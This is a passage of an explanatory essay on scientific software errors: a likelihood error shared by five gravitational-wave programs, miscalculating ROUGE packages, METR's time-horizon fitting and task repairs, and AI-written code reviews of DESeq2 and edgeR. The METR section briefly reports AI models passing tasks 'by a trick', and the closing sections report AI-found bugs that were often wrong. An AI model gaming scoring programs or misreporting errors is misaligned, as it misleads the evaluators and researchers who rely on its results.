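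The catalogue also makes later papers easier to trace. By default, its command-line program prints the citations for the model and the simulator, and each model has a permanent label. The output files record the command, the versions of the main software libraries and the operating system, a detail that readers of the NMR papers lacked. These records help readers only if the authors publish the files or report their contents. *Ultrafast genome-wide inference of pairwise coalescence times* (2023) states that it simulated the out-of-Africa model "as implemented by stdpopsim", which tells a reader where to find the code. The version number would also let a reader find the exact lines.

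*Expanding the stdpopsim species catalog, and lessons learned for realistic genome simulations* (2023) reports that the developers have since added more species. Researchers who need a history that is not in the catalogue still have to write their own, and some now publish the code. *CHARON*, a 2026 paper on estimating how many people contributed to a DNA sample, includes the msprime code for its simpler simulation in the supplement, where readers can check it.

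## Gravitational waves: one likelihood error in five programs

The check that exposed the msprime mistake works only if the second programmer doesn't make the same mistake as the first. Gravitational-wave astronomers had five programs for analysing signals from colliding black holes, and all five contained the same error in the likelihood. The error overstated the strength of some signals by up to 21 per cent and made estimates of masses and spins look too certain. The astronomers disclosed it in 2025 with a formula for its size, and in 2026 they listed which analyses they had corrected and which they had not.

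### Estimating masses from a noisy signal

Two black holes that orbit each other spiral inwards until they merge, giving off gravitational waves that slightly stretch and squeeze space. The LIGO detectors in the United States, Virgo in Italy and KAGRA in Japan pick up the waves as tiny changes in the relative lengths of their arms. The three teams publish a joint list of signals, the Gravitational-Wave Transient Catalog (GWTC).

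Most of what a detector records is noise. To estimate the properties of a source, a program works in five steps:

1. It picks trial values for the 15 quantities that describe the source, including the masses, spins, distance and position in the sky.
2. It calculates the signal that such a source would produce according to general relativity.
3. It subtracts this predicted signal from the data. If the trial values are right, only noise should remain.
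4. It calculates the likelihood of the trial values from the remainder.
5. It repeats this for a great many trial values and saves a set of samples, with more of them where the values are more probable.

The spread of the samples gives the uncertainty. Astronomers usually report a 90 per cent credible interval, which should contain the true value about 90 per cent of the time.

For step 4 the programs need this formula, summed over all frequencies:

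log likelihood = constant − Σ 2 |d − h|² / (T × S)

Here d is the data, h is the predicted signal, T is the length of the data segment and S is the expected power of the noise at that frequency. A remainder that is large compared with the expected noise lowers the likelihood.

### Tapering the data

Detector noise is far louder at some frequencies than at others, so the programs treat each frequency separately. The mathematics that splits the data into frequencies treats the segment as one cycle of a repeating pattern. Real data don't repeat, so the end of the segment doesn't match its beginning, and the jump between them spreads noise from loud frequencies into quiet ones.

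To avoid the jump, astronomers fade each data segment in and out by multiplying it by a Tukey window, a curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, stays at 1 through the middle and falls back to 0. Segments last 4 to 128 seconds, and the merger sits two seconds before the end so that the detectable signal falls in the flat part of the window.

The taper fraction α is the share of the segment taken up by the two tapers together. Tapering also removes some of the noise power, and the share that remains, β, is the average of the squared window. The flat part keeps all its power and the tapers keep three-eighths of theirs, so

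β = (1 − α) + 3α/8 = 1 − 5α/8

With one-second tapers on a four-second segment, α is 0.5 and β is 0.6875.

### The misplaced factor

All five programs wrongly divided the sum in the likelihood formula by β. This lowered the assumed noise level throughout the segment, because tapering leaves only about 69 per cent of the original noise power. But tapering removes power only from the ends of the segment. The signal is in the middle, where the noise is unchanged, so the assumed noise level there was too low. The factor belongs in the step that estimates the noise level S from tapered data, which has to compensate for the lost power.

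Dividing the sum by β multiplies the log likelihood by 1/β, which is the same as raising the likelihood to the power 1/β:

faulty likelihood = (correct likelihood)^(1/β)

Suppose the correct likelihood favours one mass over another by a factor of 10. With β at 0.6875, the program raises that factor to the power 1.45 and reports about 28. The best-fitting value doesn't change, but the alternatives look less probable than they should.

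The signal-to-noise ratio measures how loud a signal is compared with the noise. Its square is inversely proportional to the noise power, so the error overstates the ratio by 1/√β, which is 1.206 in this example. Abac, Abouelfettouh and colleagues (2025), in *GWTC-4.0*, the paper on the fourth catalogue's methods, give 1.21 for the same settings. Their β is the reciprocal of the one used here, so it appears as 1.45. The formula also reproduces the other two figures they published:

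| Data | Taper at each end | Segment | α | β | Signal-to-noise overstated by | Published figure | True values inside a "90%" interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth observing run, worst case | 1 s | 4 s | 0.50 | 0.688 | 1.206 | 1.21 | 83% |
| Fourth observing run, longer signals | 1 s | 8 s | 0.25 | 0.844 | 1.089 | 1.09 | 87% |
| First three runs, worst case | 0.4 s | 4 s | 0.20 | 0.875 | 1.069 | 1.07 | 88% |

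The last column is calculated for a bell-shaped distribution that depends almost entirely on the data. In the worst case, an interval that should miss the true value one time in ten misses it about one time in six.

Better detectors had made the error larger. By the fourth run, the detectors had so little noise near 20 hertz, the lowest frequency in most analyses, that a little leakage from lower frequencies affected the results. The astronomers therefore lengthened the tapers from 0.4 to 1 second, which raised the worst overstatement from 7 to 21 per cent.

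### Five programs with one formula

The affected programs were BayesWave, Bilby, LALInference, ParallelBilby and RIFT. ParallelBilby is a version of Bilby for large computing clusters, but the programs otherwise differ. RIFT explores the possible values on a grid that it keeps refining, and BayesWave can reconstruct a signal from small wave-like pieces without a prediction from relativity. The list may be incomplete, because *Inference with finite time series II* (Talbot, Biscoveanu and colleagues, 2026) also cites a paper on the machine-learning program DINGO as an example of the practice.

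The programs differ mostly in how they search for probable values. Agreement between two of them is good evidence that both search properly, but not that a formula they share is correct. The three brain-imaging programs also shared a wrong assumption about noise, and experiments on independently written programs have found that their errors tend to coincide. Talbot and colleagues call the factor "a widespread misconception", which fits the evidence better than a slip in one program that others copied. A programmer who wrote a sixth program from the published method would probably have included the factor too.

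### Testing the likelihood on simulated signals

Talbot and colleagues confirmed the error with a probability–probability test, a known-answer test for estimates with uncertainties. They simulated 5,000 four-second recordings with realistic noise, each containing a merger of black holes of 66 and 59 solar masses. Only the distance varied, at random between 10 and 1,000 megaparsecs (about 33 million to 3.3 billion light years). They tapered every recording with α set to 0.5, then estimated the distance with and without the factor β.

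If the method is sound, the true distance should fall in the lowest tenth of the estimated distribution in 10 per cent of the recordings, in the lowest fifth in 20 per cent, and so on. A graph of these percentages is a straight diagonal line. Without the factor, the results followed the diagonal to within the variation expected by chance. With the factor, the distributions were too narrow, so too many true distances fell in their tails and the results departed from the diagonal on both sides of the midpoint. The curve still met the diagonal at the midpoint because the error changes the width of the distribution but not its peak.

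The group also reanalysed GW150914, the first gravitational wave detected, using no taper, a light one and the heaviest one from the fourth run. The choice of taper should make hardly any difference to what astronomers infer about the black holes. With the factor, the range of probable distances shrank as the taper grew, but without it the three results did not differ significantly. Like shuffling the file order for the NMR script, this comparison can reveal an error using real data when nobody knows the right answer. It also contradicted a common belief in the field that untapered data necessarily give biased results.

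### Why earlier tests missed it

Developers had run probability–probability tests on these programs before, but with too few simulated signals. Even with the heaviest taper, Talbot and colleagues needed hundreds of signals before the test failed consistently. Developers usually simulate fewer because each signal normally requires a full analysis. Talbot and colleagues could simulate 5,000 because they varied only the distance and could calculate the likelihood directly at each value.

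The error would have been even harder to detect with the lighter tapers of the first three runs. In 100 simulations, about 88 true values instead of 90 would have fallen inside the 90 per cent intervals, and chance alone moves that count by about three. The shortfall is about a third as large as with the heaviest taper, so a test would need roughly nine times as many simulations to detect it. Passing a small test was therefore weak evidence that the intervals were right.

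A simpler check is to rescale real data so that the noise should have a standard deviation of 1 at every moment. When Talbot and colleagues did this with data from around GW150914 and included the factor, the noise in the untapered middle was too large, and more so with heavier tapers. Without the factor, the standard deviation was 1, as expected. Anyone could have done this with a single recording, but they would have had to examine the middle separately, because the tapers distort the noise statistics of the segment as a whole.

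### What changed in the published results

Talbot and colleagues conclude that every estimate of a single source's properties that the collaboration published before the correction used the faulty likelihood. Most of these estimates should therefore have wider error margins. It is unusual for a software error to change most of the results produced with the faulty code, and for a short formula to predict the approximate size of the change.

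The collaboration measured the change in one of its tests of general relativity. The theory predicts that gravitational waves of all frequencies travel at the same speed, and the modified dispersion relation test looks for departures from this. *GWTC-4.0* (2026), a companion paper on tests of relativity, gives the effects of the correction:

| | First part of the fourth run | First three runs |
|---|---|---|
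| Bayes factor for a signal against noise | 21% lower | changed by 1% |
| Standard deviation of the estimates | 7% larger | changed by 4% |
| Average shift of the mean | 2% of a standard deviation | 1% of a standard deviation |

A Bayes factor compares how well two explanations predict the data. The 21 per cent fall in the Bayes factor is unrelated to the 21 per cent overstatement of signal-to-noise. The 7 per cent increase in the standard deviation is well below the worst case because most signals don't combine the longest taper with the shortest segment.

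The correction produced no evidence against general relativity. This is unsurprising, because intervals that are too narrow exclude the true value too often, so the error was more likely to create a false conflict with the theory than to hide a real one. But it made the limits on possible deviations look tighter than the data justified. Pooling many signals would not remove this problem. As with the 90 cities in the air-pollution study, if an analysis allows for real differences between signals, some of the unexplained scatter could be wrongly attributed to them.

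### Reweighting and rerunning

The collaboration discovered the error late in preparing the fourth catalogue, when many analyses were already finished. It could rerun an analysis with the correct likelihood, which takes a lot of computing, or reweight the saved samples. Reweighting gives each sample a weight equal to its correct likelihood divided by its faulty one. Samples near the peak, which the error had made too numerous, get smaller weights than samples in the tails.

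This takes little computation, because the program has already calculated the likelihoods. It works badly if the original distribution was much too narrow, because the tails then contain few samples. Talbot and colleagues tried it on GW150914, keeping each sample with a probability proportional to its weight. They kept about 40 per cent of the samples with α at 0.1, but only 0.7 per cent with α at 0.5. Allowing repeated draws of the same samples helped somewhat, but the result was still rougher than a new run. The Bayes factors were correct in every case.

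They advise reweighting except for the shortest signals with the heaviest tapers. The collaboration's work on GW230814, an exceptionally loud signal that only one detector recorded, supports this. The team reran the main analyses and one test of relativity, found that reweighting gave consistent results, and then reweighted the remaining tests (Abac, Abouelfettouh and colleagues, 2025, *GW230814*). It had used eight seconds of data, so the error was smaller than in the worst case.

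Removing the factor is only an approximate repair. It allows reliable comparisons between a signal and noise, but the absolute probability it gives for the data is unreliable because it still depends heavily on the taper. Talbot and colleagues propose a method that first removes the frequency pattern of the noise from a longer stretch of data, then cuts off the spoiled ends. They estimate that the simple repair is good enough up to a signal-to-noise ratio of about 250, and the new method up to about 2,500. GW230814 had a ratio of 42, so the simple repair is adequate for now.

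### Which analyses were corrected

The paper on tests of relativity lists what the collaboration did with each analysis. AI evaluators could use similar status labels for their results.

| Status | Analyses |
|---|---|
| Unaffected | Polarisation of the waves; two analyses of the ringdown, the fading signal after a merger (pyRing and QNMRF); a search for later echoes with the program cWB |
| Reweighted | Strength of the weaker parts of the signal; three analyses of deviations in the signal's shape (FTI, TIGER and PCA); distortion of the objects by their spin; dispersion; direction-dependent travel of the waves; a third ringdown analysis (pSEOBNR) |
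| Rerun | Agreement between the early and late parts of a signal, for the fourth run only; acceleration along the line of sight; a search for echoes of predicted shapes |
| Left uncorrected for now | Agreement between early and late parts, for the first three runs; the residuals test, which looks for anything left after subtracting the best-fitting signal; a search for echoes with BayesWave |

According to this list, the dispersion limits include the correction and the residuals test does not. The evidence that correcting the remaining analyses would change little is indirect, and comes mainly from the small shifts in the analyses that the collaboration did correct.

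The catalogue's main estimates for new signals from the fourth run use the correct likelihood. The checks that compare predicted signals with more flexible reconstructions used older samples that contained the error, because the collaboration lacked the resources to redo all the checks. It repeated some of them with correct samples and found no significant changes.

The methods paper by Abac and colleagues describes three sets of samples for the new signals, one made with the correct likelihood, one made with the faulty likelihood, and one reweighted. Releasing the faulty set as well lets other researchers measure the error's effect on their own work, but they have to check which file they are using. *Parameter estimation for the GWTC-4.0 catalog with phenomenological waveform models* (2025), a reanalysis of the catalogue, describes the public archive differently, with faulty samples in version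 1 and reweighted ones in version 2. The reanalysis recalculated likelihoods for the saved samples before comparing them with its own, because rerunning every analysis at its higher sampling rate would have taken too much computing.

### The older signals in the current catalogue

*GWTC-5.0* (2026), the methods paper for the fifth catalogue, reports that the collaboration used the correct likelihood for all new signals but has "not corrected these past inferences" from the first three runs. Because the catalogue is cumulative, it mixes older error margins that are slightly too narrow with newer ones that are not. This affects anyone who pools the two groups or compares them to see whether newer detectors measure masses more precisely.

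The results from the first three observing runs also contain a second, unrelated error. The programs allow for uncertainty in the calibration of each detector, but for the two LIGO detectors someone had supplied the correction factors where the method required their inverses. For small corrections, this amounts to reversing the sign. The collaboration noticed the inconsistency while analysing a signal from 2024 that allowed it to infer the calibration of one detector directly. Preliminary reanalysis changed most estimates by less than the random variation between repeated runs of the same analysis, although the probable sky position of GW150914 shifted visibly.

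Readers can roughly correct older results for the window error using only the taper and segment lengths, which determine β. If an estimate is roughly bell-shaped, they can multiply its error margin by 1/√β. For a four-second signal from the first three runs, a mass of 35 ± 4 solar masses would become 35 ± 4.3.

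## Measuring AI: errors in scoring programs for summaries and for long tasks

Unlike gravitational-wave astronomers, computer scientists who score machine-written summaries usually don't publish the settings a reader needs to correct an old result. Many of them use a word-overlap score called ROUGE, and nearly all the packages one researcher tested in 2023 calculated it wrongly. He estimated that more than 2,000 papers had relied on such packages, but nobody can tell which of their scores are wrong. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, had a smaller error in its "time horizon", which measures the length of tasks an AI model can complete. An unintended term in the formula had lengthened the horizons of recent models by up to a quarter, and METR publicly corrected the figures in March 2026.

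### How ROUGE scores a summary

ROUGE compares a machine's summary with one that a person wrote. Chin-Yew Lin introduced it in 2004, and researchers have since used it for image captions, question answering and large language models. ROUGE-1 counts the single words the two texts share, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps.

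Here is an invented example:

- Person: "The mayor closed the bridge. Engineers found several cracks."
- Machine: "Engineers found a crack. The mayor closed the bridge."

Each summary has nine words, and seven of them match, so ROUGE-1 is 7/9, or 77.8 per cent. "Crack" and "cracks" count as different words. Many researchers first apply stemming, which strips endings such as the plural *s*. The two words then match, and the score rises to 8/9.

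ROUGE-L also depends on how the program splits the text into sentences. If the program compares sentence with sentence, it finds five matching words about the mayor and two about the engineers. If it treats each summary as one long sentence, it counts only the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both summaries, which is the five words "the mayor closed the bridge".

| Settings | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L |
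|---|---|---|
| Sentences split, no stemming | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| Sentences split, stemming | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| Sentences not split, no stemming | 77.8% | 55.6% |

The effects are smaller in longer texts, but they still matter. *Rogue Scores* (Grusky, 2023) measured them on a large collection of news articles. The machine summaries came from Lead-3, a crude baseline that copies the first three sentences of each article.

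| Change of settings | Change in ROUGE-1 (points) | Change in ROUGE-L (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Stemming | +1.68 | +1.31 |
| Splitting sentences at every full stop | none | −3.44 |
| Not splitting sentences | none | −11.17 |
| *For comparison: average difference between the five best models* | *0.50* | *0.53* |

A researcher who compares their own stemmed score with someone else's unstemmed score can therefore show a gain of more than three times the usual difference between leading models without improving the summaries.

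### Testing the packages against the original

Lin's program, ROUGE-1.5.5, is the standard, but other people have written packages that are easier to use. Some are wrappers, which run Lin's program through a simpler interface, and others reimplement it in new code.

Grusky downloaded the 17 such packages that at least two papers in his review had cited. He ran each one on Lead-3's summaries of about 13,000 articles, with and without stemming, and compared every score with the one from ROUGE-1.5.5. A package passed only if both its individual scores and its overall average matched. Only one passed, and its distributor also supplies a faulty package under the same name.

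According to Grusky, nobody had validated any of the 17 against the original before. Unlike the msprime example, ROUGE had many other implementations, but they were no use as a check until somebody compared them with the original. The comparison was also easy, because a correct ROUGE score is by definition the one Lin's program gives.

The most cited faulty package came from Microsoft, and 221 of the papers named it. ROUGE normally combines precision, the share of the machine's words that match, with recall, the share of the person's words that match:

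F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall ÷ (recall + β² × precision)

With β = 1, recall and precision count equally. The Microsoft package set β to 1.2, which favours recall. Grusky used the package's version history to trace this value to a confusion between two options of Lin's program. If recall is 60 per cent and precision 40 per cent, the mistake raises the score from 48.0 to 49.8. He writes that it inflated scores in hundreds of papers, but it did so only where recall was higher than precision. Nearly everyone who works on image captions uses this package, so their scores are mislabelled but still roughly comparable with one another.

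Scores can't be compared reliably when people compute them with different packages, or different releases of one package. The wrapper files2rouge had no stemming before October 2019, then offered it as an option, and from August 2020 applied it by default. BART's developers appear to have scored their language model without stemming. Anyone who repeats their evaluation with the default settings of a release from August 2020 or later will get different numbers.

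### Why nobody can pick out the wrong scores

For his review, Grusky searched the text of 100,582 machine-learning papers and found 2,834 that reported ROUGE scores.

| Software named in the paper | Papers |
|---|---|
| None | 1,835 |
| A package with scoring errors | 755 |
| A correct package | 244 |

The widely quoted figure of 76 per cent is the share of papers using faulty packages among those that named any software (755 out of 999). Grusky estimated that more than 2,000 papers were affected by assuming that the other 1,835 used faulty packages at the same rate. That rate may be too high for the early papers, which were written when there were fewer alternatives to Lin's program.

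A paper that cites a faulty package may still report correct scores. One wrapper, cited by 125 papers, always applies stemming. Its ROUGE-1 scores differed from those of Lin's program for 46 per cent of the test summaries when Lin's program ran without stemming, but matched for every summary when it ran with stemming. A package from Google, cited by 183 papers, gave correct ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores as long as the user left stemming off, but its default version of ROUGE-L was wrong for 97 per cent of the summaries.

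A reader would need to know the package, its version and the settings to check whether a particular score is wrong. Only 5 per cent of the papers listed their settings, and 12 per cent came with code that included the ROUGE evaluation. Grusky judged that 20 per cent gave enough detail to repeat the scoring. For the rest, a score of 43 could be a correct score with stemming, a correct score without it, or the result of a bug. As with the NMR script, authors had no reason to think the missing details were important.

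To demonstrate how much a score can change, Grusky also raised Lead-3's ROUGE-1 score from 40.34 to 73.89 by choosing a popular faulty package and favourable settings. The best real model in his comparison scored 47.78. He did not accuse anyone of deliberately inflating scores this way.

The EPA had organised a reanalysis of the air-pollution studies, but there was no body to do the same here. Grusky found that five of the main machine-learning conferences had no formal policy on corrections or retractions. His results apply to the packages as they stood on 1 January 2023, so anyone using a later release would have to repeat the comparison.

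### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) introduced the 50 per cent time horizon, which is the length of task that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. Length is the time a skilled person would need, and the model itself usually works several times faster. METR's chart of horizons against release dates has become one of the best-known pieces of evidence on the speed of AI progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) says that the chart also helped people campaigning for a slowdown. An error in METR's analysis therefore reaches many people who have never run its code.

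The calculation has three steps.

1. Professionals attempt each of 228 tasks, most of them in software engineering, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For 29 per cent of the tasks there is no usable time, and METR uses an expert's estimate.
2. The AI model attempts each task several times, and a scoring program marks each attempt as a pass or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the length of the task.

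The curve is a logistic one, which can be written as

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50 per cent horizon and β is the slope. If h is two hours and β is 0.6, the model should succeed on 80 per cent of 12-minute tasks, 50 per cent of two-hour tasks and 20 per cent of 20-hour tasks. With a smaller β, success falls more slowly as tasks get longer.

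### The unintended penalty

To fit the curve, METR meant to choose the values of h and β with the highest likelihood. In a research note from March 2026, METR explains that its program had instead maximised

C × (log likelihood) − β², with C = 10

The last term is a penalty on steep slopes. Statisticians often add such penalties to stop a formula with many adjustable numbers from fitting random variation in the data. METR's formula has only two adjustable numbers for each AI model, and the note describes pulling the slope towards zero as "not well motivated".

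The penalty made every curve a little too flat, which lengthened the horizon for strong models and shortened it for weak ones. The data constrain the curve's height best at medium task lengths, so a flatter curve pivots roughly around that point. A strong model succeeds on most medium-length tasks, so its curve falls to 50 per cent among longer tasks, and flattening the curve moves that crossing point to even longer ones. A weak model fails most medium-length tasks, so its curve reaches 50 per cent among shorter tasks, and flattening moves the crossing point to even shorter ones.

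The table shows this for three invented models, on the assumption that each curve keeps its height at two hours while its slope falls from 0.60 to 0.55.

| Success on two-hour tasks | 50% horizon, correct slope | 50% horizon, flattened | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% (strong) | 12.5 hours | 14.7 hours | +18% |
| 50% (middling) | 2 hours | 2 hours | none |
| 25% (weak) | 19 minutes | 16 minutes | −15% |

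The 80 per cent horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five, falls in all three rows. METR reports that the penalty had the same effects on the real models, raising the 50 per cent horizons of strong models, lowering those of weak ones and generally lowering the 80 per cent horizons.

### The correction and the margin of error

On 3 March 2026 METR raised C from 10 to 100,000, which makes the penalty too small to matter. The 50 per cent horizons of recent models fell by up to 20 per cent. The new estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon, was 11 hours 59 minutes.

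This change is small compared with the uncertainty that METR had already reported. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the suite contains few tasks that the model could not do. In January, one of the original paper's main authors wrote in METR's note on the limits of the measure that he had "no idea" whether the true horizon of the previous model, Opus 4.5, was 3.5 or 6.5 hours.

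An error can bias the results even if it fits inside the confidence interval. The interval shows how much the estimate might move, in either direction, with a different sample of tasks, whereas the penalty pushed all the strongest models up and the weakest down. This made progress look slightly faster than it was. At the growth rate METR had estimated in January, a horizon that is 25 per cent too long puts a model about six weeks ahead of its real place on the trend.

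In the research note, METR tested other choices that a reasonable analyst might have made, and several of them had a larger effect than the mistake.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on the 50% horizons of recent models |
|---|---|
| Removing the penalty | up to 20% lower |
| Using a different kind of curve | up to 35% lower |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for others |
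| Allowing for errors in the human times | perhaps 30% lower, but anywhere from 0 to 60% |
| Counting no task as longer than 8 hours | 10–15% lower |
| Drawing a different set of tasks | often a factor of two either way |

The choice of curve matters because the logistic formula predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI models occasionally fail them. A few such failures flatten the whole curve. When METR changed Opus 4.6's record so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, the 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the record had improved. A measure of ability should not fall when performance improves, and no correction to the code would prevent this, because the formula itself causes it.

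Most of METR's alternatives gave lower figures, but other choices give higher ones. METR ignores people who attempt a task and fail. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, took these failures into account and got horizons 28 to 47 per cent longer. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation in that reanalysis, so the trend is much more reliable than the figure for any one model.

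Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, found that a single slope for all AI models predicts held-out results better than METR's separate slopes on all but one of 12 measures. METR's own tests had also favoured a shared slope. Nguyen and Fithian then replaced the straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI model than a 2-minute one. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore a much smaller advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

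### The public notice

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page with its current figures, includes a dated list of changes. The entry for 3 March reads "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements" (statisticians call such penalties regularisation). The entry omits the size and direction of the change, which are in the research note, along with the faulty formula and a comparison of old and new figures for every model. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also lists the correction among the organisation's winter publications.

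METR's error was arguably as minor as the one in AFNI, but METR told readers that earlier results had been wrong, which the AFNI developers had not done. Opus 4.6 had been on the page for eleven days when METR made the correction, and the dates let anyone who copied its horizon in February see that the figure is out of date. METR also publishes its analysis code and data, so outsiders could recalculate the horizons themselves.

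### Repairing the tasks

Errors in the tasks can distort the results more than errors in the curve. A scoring program that rejects correct solutions makes AI models look weaker, and one that accepts wrong solutions makes them look stronger. A single task can have a large effect because there are few tasks of any given length. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the original version, points out that only 14 tasks were between one and four hours long, the range in which the leading models of 2025 were improving.

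In January 2026 METR released a revised task set, Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. Of the updated tasks, 40 had a new definition and 26 had a new human time; 13 had both. METR gave three main reasons for the removals and changes: some descriptions were confusing, some tasks were easy to pass by a trick, and some scoring functions had errors. It did not say how many tasks were affected by each problem.

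The estimates moved much further than they did in March, as these figures from before the correction show:

| AI model | Horizon, old tasks | Horizon, revised tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

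The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. This drop does not measure the effect of the scoring errors, because METR added new tasks at the same time and chance differences between runs also contributed. METR also switched to different software for running the tests, but a separate comparison showed that this made little difference.

METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, so the two versions do not measure quite the same thing. It gave the revised set its own version number and kept both series of results on its website. It re-estimated results for only 14 of the 33 models, partly because some older ones were no longer available. Unlike the air-pollution researchers, who still had their data, an AI evaluator may be unable to repeat an old measurement on a repaired test.

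METR also looks for scoring errors in each new evaluation. Language models and keyword searches flag attempts that may have passed by a trick, and several people then review them and change the score if necessary. This process mainly catches undeserved passes, so a correct solution that the scoring program rejects would be easier to miss.

### Measuring beyond 16 hours

By the spring of 2026, even the revised tasks were becoming too short to measure the best models reliably. None takes a person more than 30 hours, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.6 was 66 hours, more than twice the length of the longest task. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it warned on the page that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". The warning also appears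 beside the chart.

METR published an update in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are rapidly getting better at abilities that matter for AI research, and that these abilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added tasks it estimates would take people far longer than the original ones, and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. Because these times are estimates, it is still uncertain how long the tasks would take people.

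METR also added tasks that a program cannot mark as right or wrong. In one, AI models had to design new evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful, as Newsroom America reports. The models did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Grusky could test ROUGE packages against Lin's original program, but no such program gives the correct score for a research idea. To check such scores, METR would have to compare the judgements of several people, who may disagree.

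## AI systems as auditors of scientific code

Researchers rarely read the code of shared software until an odd result prompts them to, as happened with AFNI. An AI model can cheaply read a whole program without such a clue. In the studies that checked AI models' bug reports, between about a sixth and nearly half were wrong, and some of the correct ones described problems too minor to pass on.

### An AI-written review of DESeq2 and edgeR

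Geneticists use DESeq2 and edgeR to find genes that are more active in one group of samples, such as tumours, than in another, such as healthy tissue. Both programs calculate a p-value for each gene from counts of its RNA fragments. A study with three samples per group has too little data to show how noisy a single gene is, so both programs pull each gene's noise estimate towards a trend shared by all the genes.

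*Bugs and not bugs in DESeq2 and edgeR* (Pachter, 2026) reviews the source code of the two programs. The AI model Claude wrote the entire review. The computational biologist Lior Pachter only prompted the model and read the result carefully before posting it on 6 December.

Earlier benchmarks had disagreed about the two programs. In a yeast experiment with 48 replicates, both kept false discoveries under control, but on shuffled human data their false discovery rates sometimes exceeded 20 per cent when the target was 5. A benchmark can't show whether the cause is the statistical model, a default or a coding error. Claude looked for causes in the code:

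1. It read the code that the main analyses run through.
2. It measured the effect of each suspected problem on simulations and public data.
3. It checked whether the documentation described the behaviour.
4. It searched GitHub and the support site of Bioconductor, the project that distributes both programs, for earlier reports.

| Program | Finding | Kind | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| DESeq2 | Error in the likelihood-ratio test | Coding error | False-positive rate of 6.1% instead of 4.4% (nominal 5%) |
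| edgeR | Design no longer stored, since version 5.0 | Change in the software | 874 genes found instead of 1,638 |
| DESeq2 | Default test | Statistical choice | 1.6% of genes with no real difference had p-values below 0.01 (nominal 1%) |
| DESeq2 | Optional "local" noise estimate | Statistical choice | 2.7% on the same measure |
| edgeR | Quasi-likelihood test, for comparison | Statistical choice | 1.1% on the same measure |

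A likelihood-ratio test fits the data twice, with and without the difference between groups, and measures how much better the first fit is. The coding error in DESeq2's version raised the false-positive rate from 0.044 to 0.061. Among 10,000 genes with no real difference, about 610 instead of 440 would have p-values below 0.05 before correction for multiple tests. The rate rose when the size factors, which adjust for how much RNA the laboratory sequenced from each sample, varied as they do in single-cell data. The error changed few results on bulk samples, which pool RNA from many cells.

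An edgeR user supplies a design that records each sample's group and, optionally, its batch. Samples from the same batch tend to resemble each other for reasons unrelated to biology, and recording the batch lets edgeR account for this. Since version 5.0, the function that estimates the noise no longer stores the design. If the user doesn't supply it again at the next step, edgeR can drop the batch term and treat differences between batches as noise. In Claude's example, this reduced the number of genes found by 47 per cent. A script that relied on the old behaviour could therefore lose findings after an upgrade, much as the NMR script began to give wrong shifts on a new computer.

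Like the S-PLUS function, DESeq2's default test contains no coding error. It compares each gene's result with a normal curve, which does not account for uncertainty about the noise. That uncertainty is large with three samples per group, and the test produced 60 per cent more p-values below 0.01 than it should have in the simulation. edgeR's quasi-likelihood test accounts for the uncertainty and came close to the nominal rate. Pachter's post describes this as a choice, not a bug, but warns users with few samples about it. It also favours edgeR's handling of outliers and DESeq2's estimates of how much a gene's activity has changed.

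Such comparisons are easier to dispute than a measured error rate. Claude also tested the programs on null data by dividing data from real mice into groups with no true difference between them. Which program reported fewer differences depended on whether the design included the sequencing batch, so the simulation doesn't settle which is safer. Pachter is a co-author of the benchmark that introduced a rival program, sleuth. The post's first figure comes from that benchmark, in which only sleuth kept its false discoveries within the stated rate. The comparisons between programs therefore need an independent check, but this is no reason to doubt the figure of 0.061, which others can recompute.

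Claude examined the development versions, DESeq2 1.55.3 and edgeR 5.1.3. Most published papers used earlier releases, so someone would have to check those for the likelihood-ratio error before counting affected papers. Three of the problems were already known: a bug in DESeq2's shrinkage of estimates, a minor DESeq2 issue, and the failure of edgeR's development code to build. Claude found no earlier report of the others. The maintainers' view matters most for the edgeR change, because they may have stopped storing the design on purpose. If so, the fault would be that they didn't warn users whose scripts depended on the stored design.

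### The claim of 872 errors in astrophysics

In November 2026, Casey Handmer announced on X that a project using Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. The computer scientist Greg Durrett replied in *In defense of astrophysics* (2026) that many of them were the AI's errors, not the astronomers'.

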